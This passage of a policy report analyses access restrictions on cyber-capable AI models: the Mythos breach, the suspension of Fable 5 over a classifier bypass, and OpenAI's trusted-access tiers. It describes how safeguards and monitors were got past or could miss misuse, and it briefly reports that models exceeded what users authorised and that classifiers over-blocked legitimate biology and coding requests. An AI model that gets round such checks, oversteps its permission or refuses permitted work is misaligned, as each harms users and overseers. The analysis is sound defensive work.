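David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He thought that thousands of people at the 40 or so admitted companies probably had access, and that each addition made it more likely that the wrong person would gain access.

The formula used earlier for leaks supports him. Suppose 40 organisations have access, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of a lapse that lets in an outsider. The chance of at least one lapse in a year is then 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent, even if each organisation is fairly careful.

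The same formula indicates how much more careful the members would have to be as the programme grew:

| Organisations with access | At least one lapse, if each has a 1% yearly risk | At least one lapse, if each has a 0.2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 8% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 33% |

With 200 members, each would need to be five times as reliable to keep the overall risk the same as it was with 40. Anthropic's security requirements for new members may achieve some of this, but outsiders can't judge how much without knowing them.

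One careless organisation can offset much of the others' care. If one of the 40 has a 20 per cent yearly risk and the other 39 still have 1 per cent each, the chance of at least one lapse rises to 46 per cent. Reducing the careless organisation's risk to 1 per cent lowers that chance to 33 per cent. Halving the risk at each of the other 39 instead lowers it to about 34 per cent. A developer with limited time should therefore look for its least secure partner first.

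The developer also has to know who its partners are. The contractor in this case was working for Anthropic, and no report identifies it as a member of Glasswing, so checking the members' security might not have prevented the breach. The 40 in the example should be the number of organisations whose staff or systems can reach the model, including the developer's suppliers and its partners' suppliers. Shared suppliers also make the organisations less independent. If one contractor serves ten of them, a single lapse there could expose the model through any of the ten.

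Even an authorised partner can cause concern. An article on US Representative Liccardo's official website reports that the Trump administration grew worried about a South Korean telecommunications company to which Anthropic had given access to Mythos. A developer and a government may disagree about whom to trust, and they will have more chances to disagree when a programme covers more than 15 countries.

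### Why monitoring may have missed the group

Anthropic could in principle have noticed the intruders by monitoring use of the model, but its statement about investigating a report suggests that it learned of the breach from the press.

The content of the requests may have revealed little, because a monitor that looks for cyberattacks will not flag someone who is building a website. Content monitoring is also unusually hard in a programme like Glasswing, where members legitimately ask the model to find flaws and sometimes to demonstrate that an attacker could use them. A criminal's requests for the same things would look much like a member's, and would arguably be less unusual there than the requests for harmless websites.

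Checking who is sending a request and whose software it concerns would probably be more useful. A developer could tie each account to one named person and an approved device, and ask members to register the code they intend to search. An outsider using a contractor's access would then also have to imitate the contractor's devices and working habits. These checks slow down honest users, and a dishonest contractor with his own device could still get past some of them.

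### What the restriction still achieved

Nothing in the public record suggests that the group obtained the model's weights. Without them, it could not remove the model's trained refusals or give other people a working copy. The group could only send requests to a model running on computers it did not control, and Anthropic could stop this by withdrawing access. Meta could not do the same after LLaMA's weights leaked.

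For a hosted model, detecting a lapse in access controls quickly is almost as valuable as preventing one, because an intruder loses access to the model as soon as the developer fixes the lapse.

However, ending access does not undo what an intruder has already done. If Anthropic's engineers could get an exploit overnight, a criminal with the same access for two weeks might have collected several. These would keep working after Anthropic closed his account, until someone repaired the flaws. Project Glasswing offers some protection, because its members were using the same model to search important software and may have found and repaired some of the same flaws.

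The reports describe no cyberattack or other serious harm by the group, but this is due more to the group's choices than to the restriction. As The Next Web remarks, good intentions are not a reliable safeguard when a tool can produce working exploits by itself.

### Does the breach discredit limited release?

Tech Brew argues that a cautious rollout doesn't work if access to the model isn't secure, and that other groups may have used the model without telling a journalist. Schappert asks readers to imagine what would happen if the next people to get in were criminals. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that there were security lapses around Mythos from the beginning, when the public first learned of the model because Anthropic had left details of it in a database that anyone could open.

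Lindner went further and told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group had got in, "it's already been breached by China". He offered no direct evidence, and his inference is weakened by the fact that this group, unlike most Discord groups, had a member with a contractor's access. But a foreign intelligence service could recruit such a person, and it would have no reason to reveal its access to Bloomberg. Suspicion that a China-linked group had reached Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview, later contributed to US restrictions on that model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

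The Next Web takes a more moderate view, that the breach undermined the logic of limited release "without entirely defeating it". This seems right. The alternative was a public release, which would have given the model to anyone with an account on the first day. The restriction let in a few unauthorised people but still kept out nearly everyone else, because most would-be attackers don't know anyone at one of Anthropic's contractors.

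This reply is less reassuring about the attackers who matter most, because they seek access deliberately. This group was curious about new models, but others would want to use the model as a weapon, and some of them would have far more money and patience. The breach is therefore fairly strong evidence that Glasswing's early controls could not have stopped a capable state, but much weaker evidence that they failed to stop ordinary criminals.

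The critics have a stronger case when they doubt that the approach can work for many more users. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If 200,000 members each had a one in 10,000 chance of a lapse per year, about 20 lapses would occur every year. Anthropic has limited later versions of the model to a small set of vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it said that a general release of such abilities would need much stronger safeguards against misuse, which to its knowledge no developer had yet built.

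## Claude Fable 5: a public model suspended over one bypass

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model at least as capable as Mythos Preview, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using it, after learning that researchers had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic shut the model down for everyone until 1 July.

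### One model in two forms

In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing and said it hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. In June, it released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to anyone. Mythos 5 had the same weights but fewer safeguards, and only vetted partners could use it, beginning with Glasswing's members. In its launch post, Anthropic also promised selected biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards turned off and the cybersecurity safeguards left on.

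The most important extra safeguards were classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a two-stage cybersecurity classifier. A probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Other classifiers screen for requests about biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train a rival model on Fable's answers.

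In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and the app tells the user. Programs that use the API get a refusal unless their developers have switched on this fallback.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, which lets it look for attacks spread over many requests.

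### What the model could do without its safeguards

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a full working exploit for a Firefox flaw | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| Share of the steps towards a full exploit completed, for flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Known flaws in open-source software reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

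The comparison with Opus 4.8 matters most, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block. Mythos 5 was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing a known flaw, but about ten times as likely to turn a Firefox flaw into a working exploit. The classifiers therefore protect mainly against exploits and the attacks built from them. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's defences, so an exploit that worked in the test might not work against a real user.

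The UK AI Security Institute tested early versions of Mythos 5 on its simulated networks. The model finished one network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, the same as the later version of Mythos Preview. No model finished a similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, although Mythos 5 often reached step 21 of 23. The institute concluded, as it had for Mythos Preview, that the model could attack small, weakly secured networks from the inside.

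Anthropic treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease expert beat all three teams that had one. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that their plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Only six teams took part, and a plan that looks good on paper may still fail in a laboratory.

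Anthropic also admitted that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Fable's classifiers make no difference to such an attacker, for whom the least protected copy is the one on Anthropic's servers.

### How the safeguards did in tests

Anthropic's conclusion was that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Several groups had tried before the release:

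| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two bypasses, each for a single fairly simple task |
| Private competition | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier bypass | A Firefox exploit |
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks, then some steps of longer attacks |
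| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of short tasks completed, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 |

These results are good but call for some caution, because the public competition and most of the outside companies tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's, rather than Fable itself. Competitors also had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks as a serious criminal would.

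The institute's result is the least favorable to Anthropic. Its testers got answers about finding and exploiting flaws within hours. They could not reliably get a complete long attack, but they were still working on it when Fable 5 came out. The institute warned that its testing was rushed and that the time it took should not be used to compare the strength of these safeguards with others.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. That claim doesn't cover an attacker who has several months.

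### Release, shutdown and return

The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive relied on export controls, which limit the goods and technologies foreigners may obtain. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known US use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

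The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. An access control can separate users only by something the developer can check, such as whether an account has been banned.

The order also covered Mythos 5, so it limited who could use the underlying model, a much broader measure than repairing one safeguard. The bypass of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made no difference to Glasswing members who already had a version without them.

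On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that over 100 companies and federal agencies regained access. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because its users had been vetted. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

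### A dispute over what the bypass was worth

Researchers at Amazon had found the bypass. Amazon is a Glasswing partner and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it had business reasons to want Fable to succeed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

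Bove reports that the government feared hostile users could get past the model's safeguards and misuse it. Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company considered the bypass narrow and said that if such findings were grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, nearly all new releases would stop.

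It also repeated the work with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. If this is right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing he couldn't get from a model that is free to download, so shutting Fable down took nothing useful away from him.

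Anthropic had an interest in this result. The best outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who received the Amazon paper from Anthropic. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* quotes her as saying that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The flaws were either already known or planted by the researchers. She judged the work defensive and thought a developer could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

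Many other security experts took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it within days, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that attackers would keep their tools while defenders lost theirs, and pointed out that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. If Moussouris was right, the others had not read the paper, so the number of signatures is weaker evidence about the bypass itself than it seems.

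The letter's two main arguments also conflict. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes the signatories' view that models of this class are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If so, defenders could have switched to GPT-5.5 for a few weeks and lost little. If the models are much better than the rest, as Anthropic's Firefox results suggest, defenders suffered a real loss, but the government also had a real reason to worry about who could use the models.

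In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos explains that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. Nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and Amazon did not claim otherwise. Losing Mythos 5 could therefore hurt defenders even if the bypass of Fable gave attackers almost nothing.

Some people doubted that the decision was about security. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration had weakened other export controls and was openly hostile to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models. These are reasons for suspicion, but they don't show whether the bypass was dangerous.

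On the public evidence, Anthropic had the better case about Amazon's finding. Its claim on 30 June that all the bypasses reported so far were minor was less convincing. The UK AI Security Institute had obtained answers about exploiting software, and sometimes several steps of a malicious task, as Anthropic itself disclosed on the day of the release. These results look more serious than anything the Amazon researchers are known to have found.

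### What changed on return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. The company says researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Requests that the new classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which, by Anthropic's account, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Opus's own safeguards may stop some of these requests, but the change probably did little to limit attackers, and did more to settle the dispute with the government.

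The company also promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report bypasses, and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

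### How many legitimate requests were blocked

At launch Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It did not say how many of those sessions were harmful, but nearly all must have been harmless. If the rate was exactly 5 per cent and one session in 10,000 was malicious, the classifiers would interrupt 50,000 of every million sessions. At most 100 of those would be malicious, so at least 99.8 per cent of the interruptions would affect legitimate users.

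An average also doesn't show who those users were. During launch week the website seconds0, whose author is unidentified, tested Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. The classifier blocked 43 (36 per cent), including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The overall figure depends on how many biology questions the author included, so it isn't an estimate for ordinary use. But the pattern fits Anthropic's statement that Fable would hand over most biology and chemistry requests for now.

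The system card gives a far lower figure. Fable refused 0.01 per cent of harmless but sensitive requests through the API and 0.49 per cent in the chat app. The difference may be partly one of definition, because a request passed to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer and so may not count as a refusal. A student with a biology question loses little when this happens, but a security engineer who needs the stronger model may lose the whole value of the product.

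Anthropic acknowledged that the July classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained within days about blocked biology questions and tighter limits on coding. Moussouris objected to "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in the way of defenders.

Anthropic later loosened its classifiers. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block 60 per cent fewer harmless cybersecurity requests, partly because the new model is allowed to help users find security flaws, though still not to write exploits for them. Most of what the Amazon researchers had obtained through a bypass in June was therefore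 permitted less than three months later.

### Narrow and universal bypasses

If safeguards were required never to fail, Fable 5 would have stayed offline permanently, along with every other capable public model. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent all bypasses, and the tests of earlier models support this. A workable standard therefore has to distinguish between kinds of bypass, and Anthropic sorts them into three categories.

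Anthropic classes Amazon's finding as a minor bypass, which gets the model to do something that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one dangerous task, such as writing an exploit for a particular flaw, while a universal bypass unlocks a whole class of dangerous tasks.

An attack costs less with a universal bypass than with bypasses that each work on only one task. Suppose a skilled attacker's time is worth $1,000 a day, each bypass takes him five days to find, and his attack involves ten blocked tasks. With single-task bypasses, he needs 50 days, worth $50,000, and the developer may have closed the first bypass before he finds the last. With a universal bypass, he needs five days, worth $5,000. If he posts it online, a thousand other people can use it for free until the developer notices.

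A narrow bypass can still be dangerous because an attacker doesn't have to use Fable for everything. If an attack involves ten tasks, an open-weight model may be good enough for nine of them, and a bypass that unlocks only the tenth would let the attacker finish. The risk from a bypass therefore depends on what it adds to the attacker's other tools, as well as on how many tasks it unlocks.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scoring system for bypasses, and its proposal includes both questions. It would also score how easy it is to turn the bypass into an attack and how easily other people could find the technique. A bypass that worked once after hundreds of attempts by an expert would score low on these last two measures, while one that works the first time for anyone who copies it would score high.

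### How layers raise the cost

Anthropic combines classifiers with trained refusals, monitoring and account bans, an approach known as defence in depth. No layer has to be perfect, because the others can still stop an attacker who gets past it.

Suppose a classifier randomly misses one harmful request in a hundred. An attacker who can try 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes each account after ten attempts, the attacker has only about a 10 per cent chance per account and will need around ten accounts on average. Each new account takes time, may require another payment card, and gives the developer another chance to recognise the attacker. Closing accounts therefore makes the attack slower and more expensive, even though the classifier is no better.

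A long attack gives the layers more chances to block it. If a bypass works on 80 per cent of requests and an attack takes 32 requests, as in The Last Ones, the chance that all 32 get through is below 0.1 per cent. This may help explain why the UK AI Security Institute got answers to single questions within hours but could not reliably get a complete attack. If the bypass works on 99 per cent of requests, the chance rises to 72 per cent, so a modest improvement in a bypass can make it far more useful.

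These calculations assume that failures are independent, and often they aren't. A disguise that gets past one layer may get past the next, and a technique that works once will usually work again until somebody blocks it. The 30-day records can help Anthropic find out what got through and retrain the classifier. The drawback is that business customers must let Anthropic keep data that some would prefer it deleted.

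### Safety cases for misuse safeguards

If layers only make a bypass harder, someone has to decide how hard it must be. The UK AI Security Institute has worked on answering this with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power.

In 2025 researchers from the institute helped write an example of how a hypothetical developer could assess its safeguards against misuse. The developer first hires testers to attack the safeguards and measures how much effort a bypass takes. It then uses that measurement to model how many would-be attackers would give up, how many would persist, and how much harm they would do. It keeps updating the estimate after release. If somebody finds an easier bypass, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has to respond before it passes the agreed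 limit.

Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model for a serious cyberattack, and one in a hundred of those who get past the safeguards would succeed. If a bypass takes an hour, perhaps 900 persist long enough to get through, and nine attacks succeed each year. If it takes five days of expert work, perhaps 100 persist, and one attack succeeds each year. If it takes two months, perhaps ten persist, and one attack succeeds every ten years. The risk never reaches zero, but the developer and the government can debate a specific estimate of it.

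This approach would have treated the June findings differently than the government did. The bypass found by Amazon's researchers would barely change the estimate if other models could do everything the researchers got from Fable. The institute's unfinished bypass could change it a great deal, because finishing it would show that a few days of expert work were enough for a complete attack.

The figures for how many people would attack and how soon they would give up are largely guesses, as in the earlier formula for malicious users. Testers who work for a few days may overestimate the effort a patient criminal needs, especially if he can buy a bypass. A developer that writes its own safety case has a reason to choose convenient assumptions, so an outsider with access to the model has to check them.

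A safety case also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. Defense One (2026) reports that the signatories of the open letter asked for transparent enforcement that gives companies "appropriate time" to fix a problem. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a legal process based on technical facts. Its proposed scores would help establish those facts, but they don't yet define how severe a bypass must be before a model is taken offline, or how many days a developer has to repair a less severe one.

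## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: access by identity and by government approval

Anthropic had to shut down Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. OpenAI checks the identity of people who want its strongest cybersecurity tools. This approach, in which a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the general public, is known as trusted access. According to later press reports, the White House also began choosing who got early access to new models.

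### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, to about 20 customers and told the government who they were. It released the model to the public on 9 July. OpenAI rated the model "High" in cybersecurity, one level below its top rating, "Critical".

A preview this small and short gives outsiders little chance of getting access. If each customer had the 1 per cent yearly chance of a lapse assumed earlier for Project Glasswing members, the chance that an outsider got in during those 13 days was about 0.7 per cent. But this protection ended on 9 July, when anyone with an account could use the model and only its safeguards remained to stop an attacker.

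An executive order that June set up a voluntary government review of up to 30 days. It's hard to say how voluntary it was. Two weeks before OpenAI's preview, the government had ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its models, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to cooperate.

### Who can join Daybreak

OpenAI runs its trusted access through Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme it introduced in May 2026 and split into two tiers in August, according to The Hacker News (2026). Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for people who look for new flaws and write exploits to test them.

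Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18 and have a paid plan, and OpenAI doesn't offer the programme in every region. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes government ID checks and "know-your-customer" checks, which banks also use to confirm a client's identity. Applicants also need a hardware security key, a small device used to log in. A login stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count.

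Organisations apply through a separate process, in which they describe their business and the security work they plan to do. OpenAI considers their identity, the risk, the purpose and how much they could contribute to cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

Customers also accept strict terms, which OpenAI lists in English on the Telugu version of its application page. Only the customer's own staff may use the access, and only for authorised, defensive purposes. The customer must report any change in the information it gave, and it can't share or sell its access without written consent. If somebody misuses its account and a third party sues OpenAI, the customer pays, without the usual cap on its liability.

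Most of this depends on the applicant telling the truth. A passport or driving licence establishes a name and an age, but someone planning an attack may have a genuine one.

### What each tier unlocks

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's rules for the main models were as follows:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
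| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except in an organisation approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which announced the two tiers, explains that Blue removes the system that screens requests to GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Red adds GPT-5.6 Cyber, a version of the same model trained further to refuse less and to get better at tasks such as building exploits.

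OpenAI tested how often each version would go along with advanced requests, for example to develop a chain of exploits or get around a login:

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary account | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber, the previous specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber with Red | 95.0% |

This internal test counts whether the model complied, which is easier than doing the job well. Still, the gap is so large that, for this kind of request, someone who lies to get into Blue probably gains almost nothing, while someone who gets into Red gains a great deal. It therefore makes sense for OpenAI to check Red applicants more carefully.

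Blue can still be dangerous, though. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a robotics startup co-founder who looks for security flaws as a hobby, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue to search code in which he had found a bug years before. Within two hours, the model found a severe flaw that could have let an attacker take control of servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. Justicz reported it, and the maintainers fixed it. He says he joined the programme just by uploading a photo of his driver's licence.

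### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and delayed the release. In September it classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Daybreak customers got access first, on 3 September, and the paid ChatGPT plans were to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The public version helps with defence but refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI restricted the full capability to a small group.

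Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra resisted bypasses much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour. But its written reasoning was harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions. That matters more for Red than for the public, because OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring when it reduces refusals.

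OpenAI decided in late September not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at staying within what the user had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Vetting users doesn't protect against this fault, because the model might attack something that an honest user never asked it to touch.

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra with extra training for finding and exploiting software flaws. It rated this model Critical too. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to help write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. When OpenAI left out its usual safety instructions, the model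 exceeded its permitted limits in 0.07 per cent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. These figures come from OpenAI and have had little independent checking so far.

Early users included Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI planned to admit all approved Red customers over the following weeks, but it still required separate approval at the end of November.

Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical and both open to paying subscribers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that, in an internal test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the new Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, up from 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The new Sol did so in 50.5 per cent, at a quarter of the new Astra's price for developers. In a separate test by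 the security firm Irregular, no model solved any of the 15 hardest challenges, which had fully protected targets.

The new models' safeguards were also easier to bypass than GPT-6 Astra's in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted the refusals. It tightened the default restrictions too, and admitted that the tighter defaults block some legitimate research and make the models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

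An attacker who can't get access to Red can still try to bypass the public version's safeguards. Once that becomes the easier route, stricter vetting for Red does little to stop him, even though Red would be more dangerous in his hands.

### How OpenAI watches members and removes them

After approval, an administrator still has to switch the access on for particular people or projects, and the user then has to turn it on for the request. Members still get refusals, and OpenAI can block a request that looks risky or pass it to another model.

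OpenAI supervises GPT-6 Cyber most closely. It monitors the model for signs of cyber misuse, compares the model's behaviour with what the user is allowed to do, and limits requests that could cause severe harm to critical infrastructure. By default, requests from other programs must come from a network OpenAI has already approved.

Individuals lose access if they switch off the extra account security or no longer have a qualifying key. To regain it, they must go through another identity check, which may not succeed. For organisations, the terms let OpenAI suspend access without a refund whenever it decides, in its "sole discretion", that this is necessary. If someone fails the identity check, support staff can't overrule the result or explain the reasons for it.

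OpenAI's verification process has also had a technical fault, for which the company apologises in its troubleshooting guide. After correcting the fault, OpenAI removed access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It doesn't explain the fault, but the most natural reading is that some people had been given access without a proper check.

### Why an accurate check rejects mostly honest people

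Suppose 100,000 people apply to a programme like Daybreak and ten of them plan an attack. Suppose also that the check catches 99 per cent of the attackers and wrongly rejects only 1 per cent of the honest applicants.

It will reject about ten attackers and about 1,000 honest people, which is 1 per cent of the 99,990 honest people. So about 99 of every 100 people it rejects have done nothing wrong. The GPT-2 detector had the same problem with human writing.

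In general, let m be the share of applicants who are malicious, d the share of those whom the check catches, and f the share of honest applicants whom it wrongly rejects. Then

honest share of rejections = f(1 − m) / (f(1 − m) + dm)

The result depends heavily on how rare the attackers are:

| Attackers among 100,000 applicants | Attackers caught | Honest people wrongly rejected | Attackers admitted (average) | Honest share of rejections |
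|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 99% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 10 | 20% | 1% | 8 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 10 | 50% |

In the first row, the check cuts the number of attackers a hundredfold and inconveniences one honest applicant in a hundred, which may be well worth it if an attack could do serious damage. But the row also rules out treating a rejection as evidence of guilt. If a developer passed its list of rejected applicants to the police or to its competitors, nearly everyone on the list would be innocent.

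The third row is the most worrying because eight of the ten attackers get in, while the burden on honest people is the same. An identity check may well be closer to this row than to the first, because it mostly detects fake documents, and an attacker can use his own real ones. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell which row Daybreak is in.

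The fourth row could also be realistic, because attackers seek out this kind of access. In that case, a check rejects fewer honest people for each attacker it stops, but it also lets more attackers through.

### Borrowed accounts and members who turn

An attacker who expects to fail the check may try to use somebody else's account. The hardware key is a good defence against this. He can trick a member into revealing a password, but he can't copy the secret stored on the key, so he has to get hold of the key itself or take over a computer where the member has already logged in. Even someone with a valid recovery code has to wait 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice.

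The programme's size still adds risk. OpenAI told Fernholz that "thousands" of security professionals take part. If there are 5,000, and each has a one in a thousand chance per year of losing control of an account, unauthorised people will gain control of about five accounts a year. If keys make this ten times less likely, the average drops to one every two years. But with access as powerful as Red's, even one account may be enough to cause serious harm.

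A key can't stop a member from lending his access to a friend or typing in the friend's requests himself. The terms forbid this, so OpenAI could close the account, but only if it found out.

The vetted person may also be the attacker. He may have lied from the start, or he may have turned malicious years after joining, as Linwei Ding did at Google. OpenAI can catch someone who turns malicious later only by noticing a change in his behavior.

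Comparing a member's activity with his authorisation should catch him if he uses the model on another company's network. It will help much less if he looks for flaws in Linux or Firefox on his own machine, because he is allowed to test software there and his requests look like an honest researcher's, as a criminal's would have in Project Glasswing. Nothing looks wrong until he uses a flaw he has found against somebody else, which he can do without the model.

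Vetting still gives OpenAI his name. If investigators trace an attack to a flaw he found with the model, the company's records could lead them to him. This should deter a professional with a career to lose, but it will not deter someone who expects to die in the attack or who lives where the police won't look for him.

### Defenders who can't get in

In August, security workers were already complaining about high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI offered Blue to solve this problem for most of them, but Blue has become less effective at that as the models have improved. Since OpenAI doesn't normally give individuals Red, an independent researcher who has shown his ID and bought a key faces the same restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra as any other subscriber. Justicz told Fernholz that OpenAI seemed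 to have made Blue less useful for finding flaws.

His case supports both sides of the argument. A rule that only security companies may use such models would have denied him access, and the flaw in Ubuntu might still be there for a criminal to find. But if a hobbyist can get access with a photograph and find a flaw like that in two hours, someone who wouldn't report it could do the same.

Money is another obstacle. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits, which is a lot more for a volunteer who maintains free software than for a bank. OpenAI has promised $1 billion to subsidise access for government agencies and essential service providers with limited resources. That should help a small water company, but it might not have helped Justicz.

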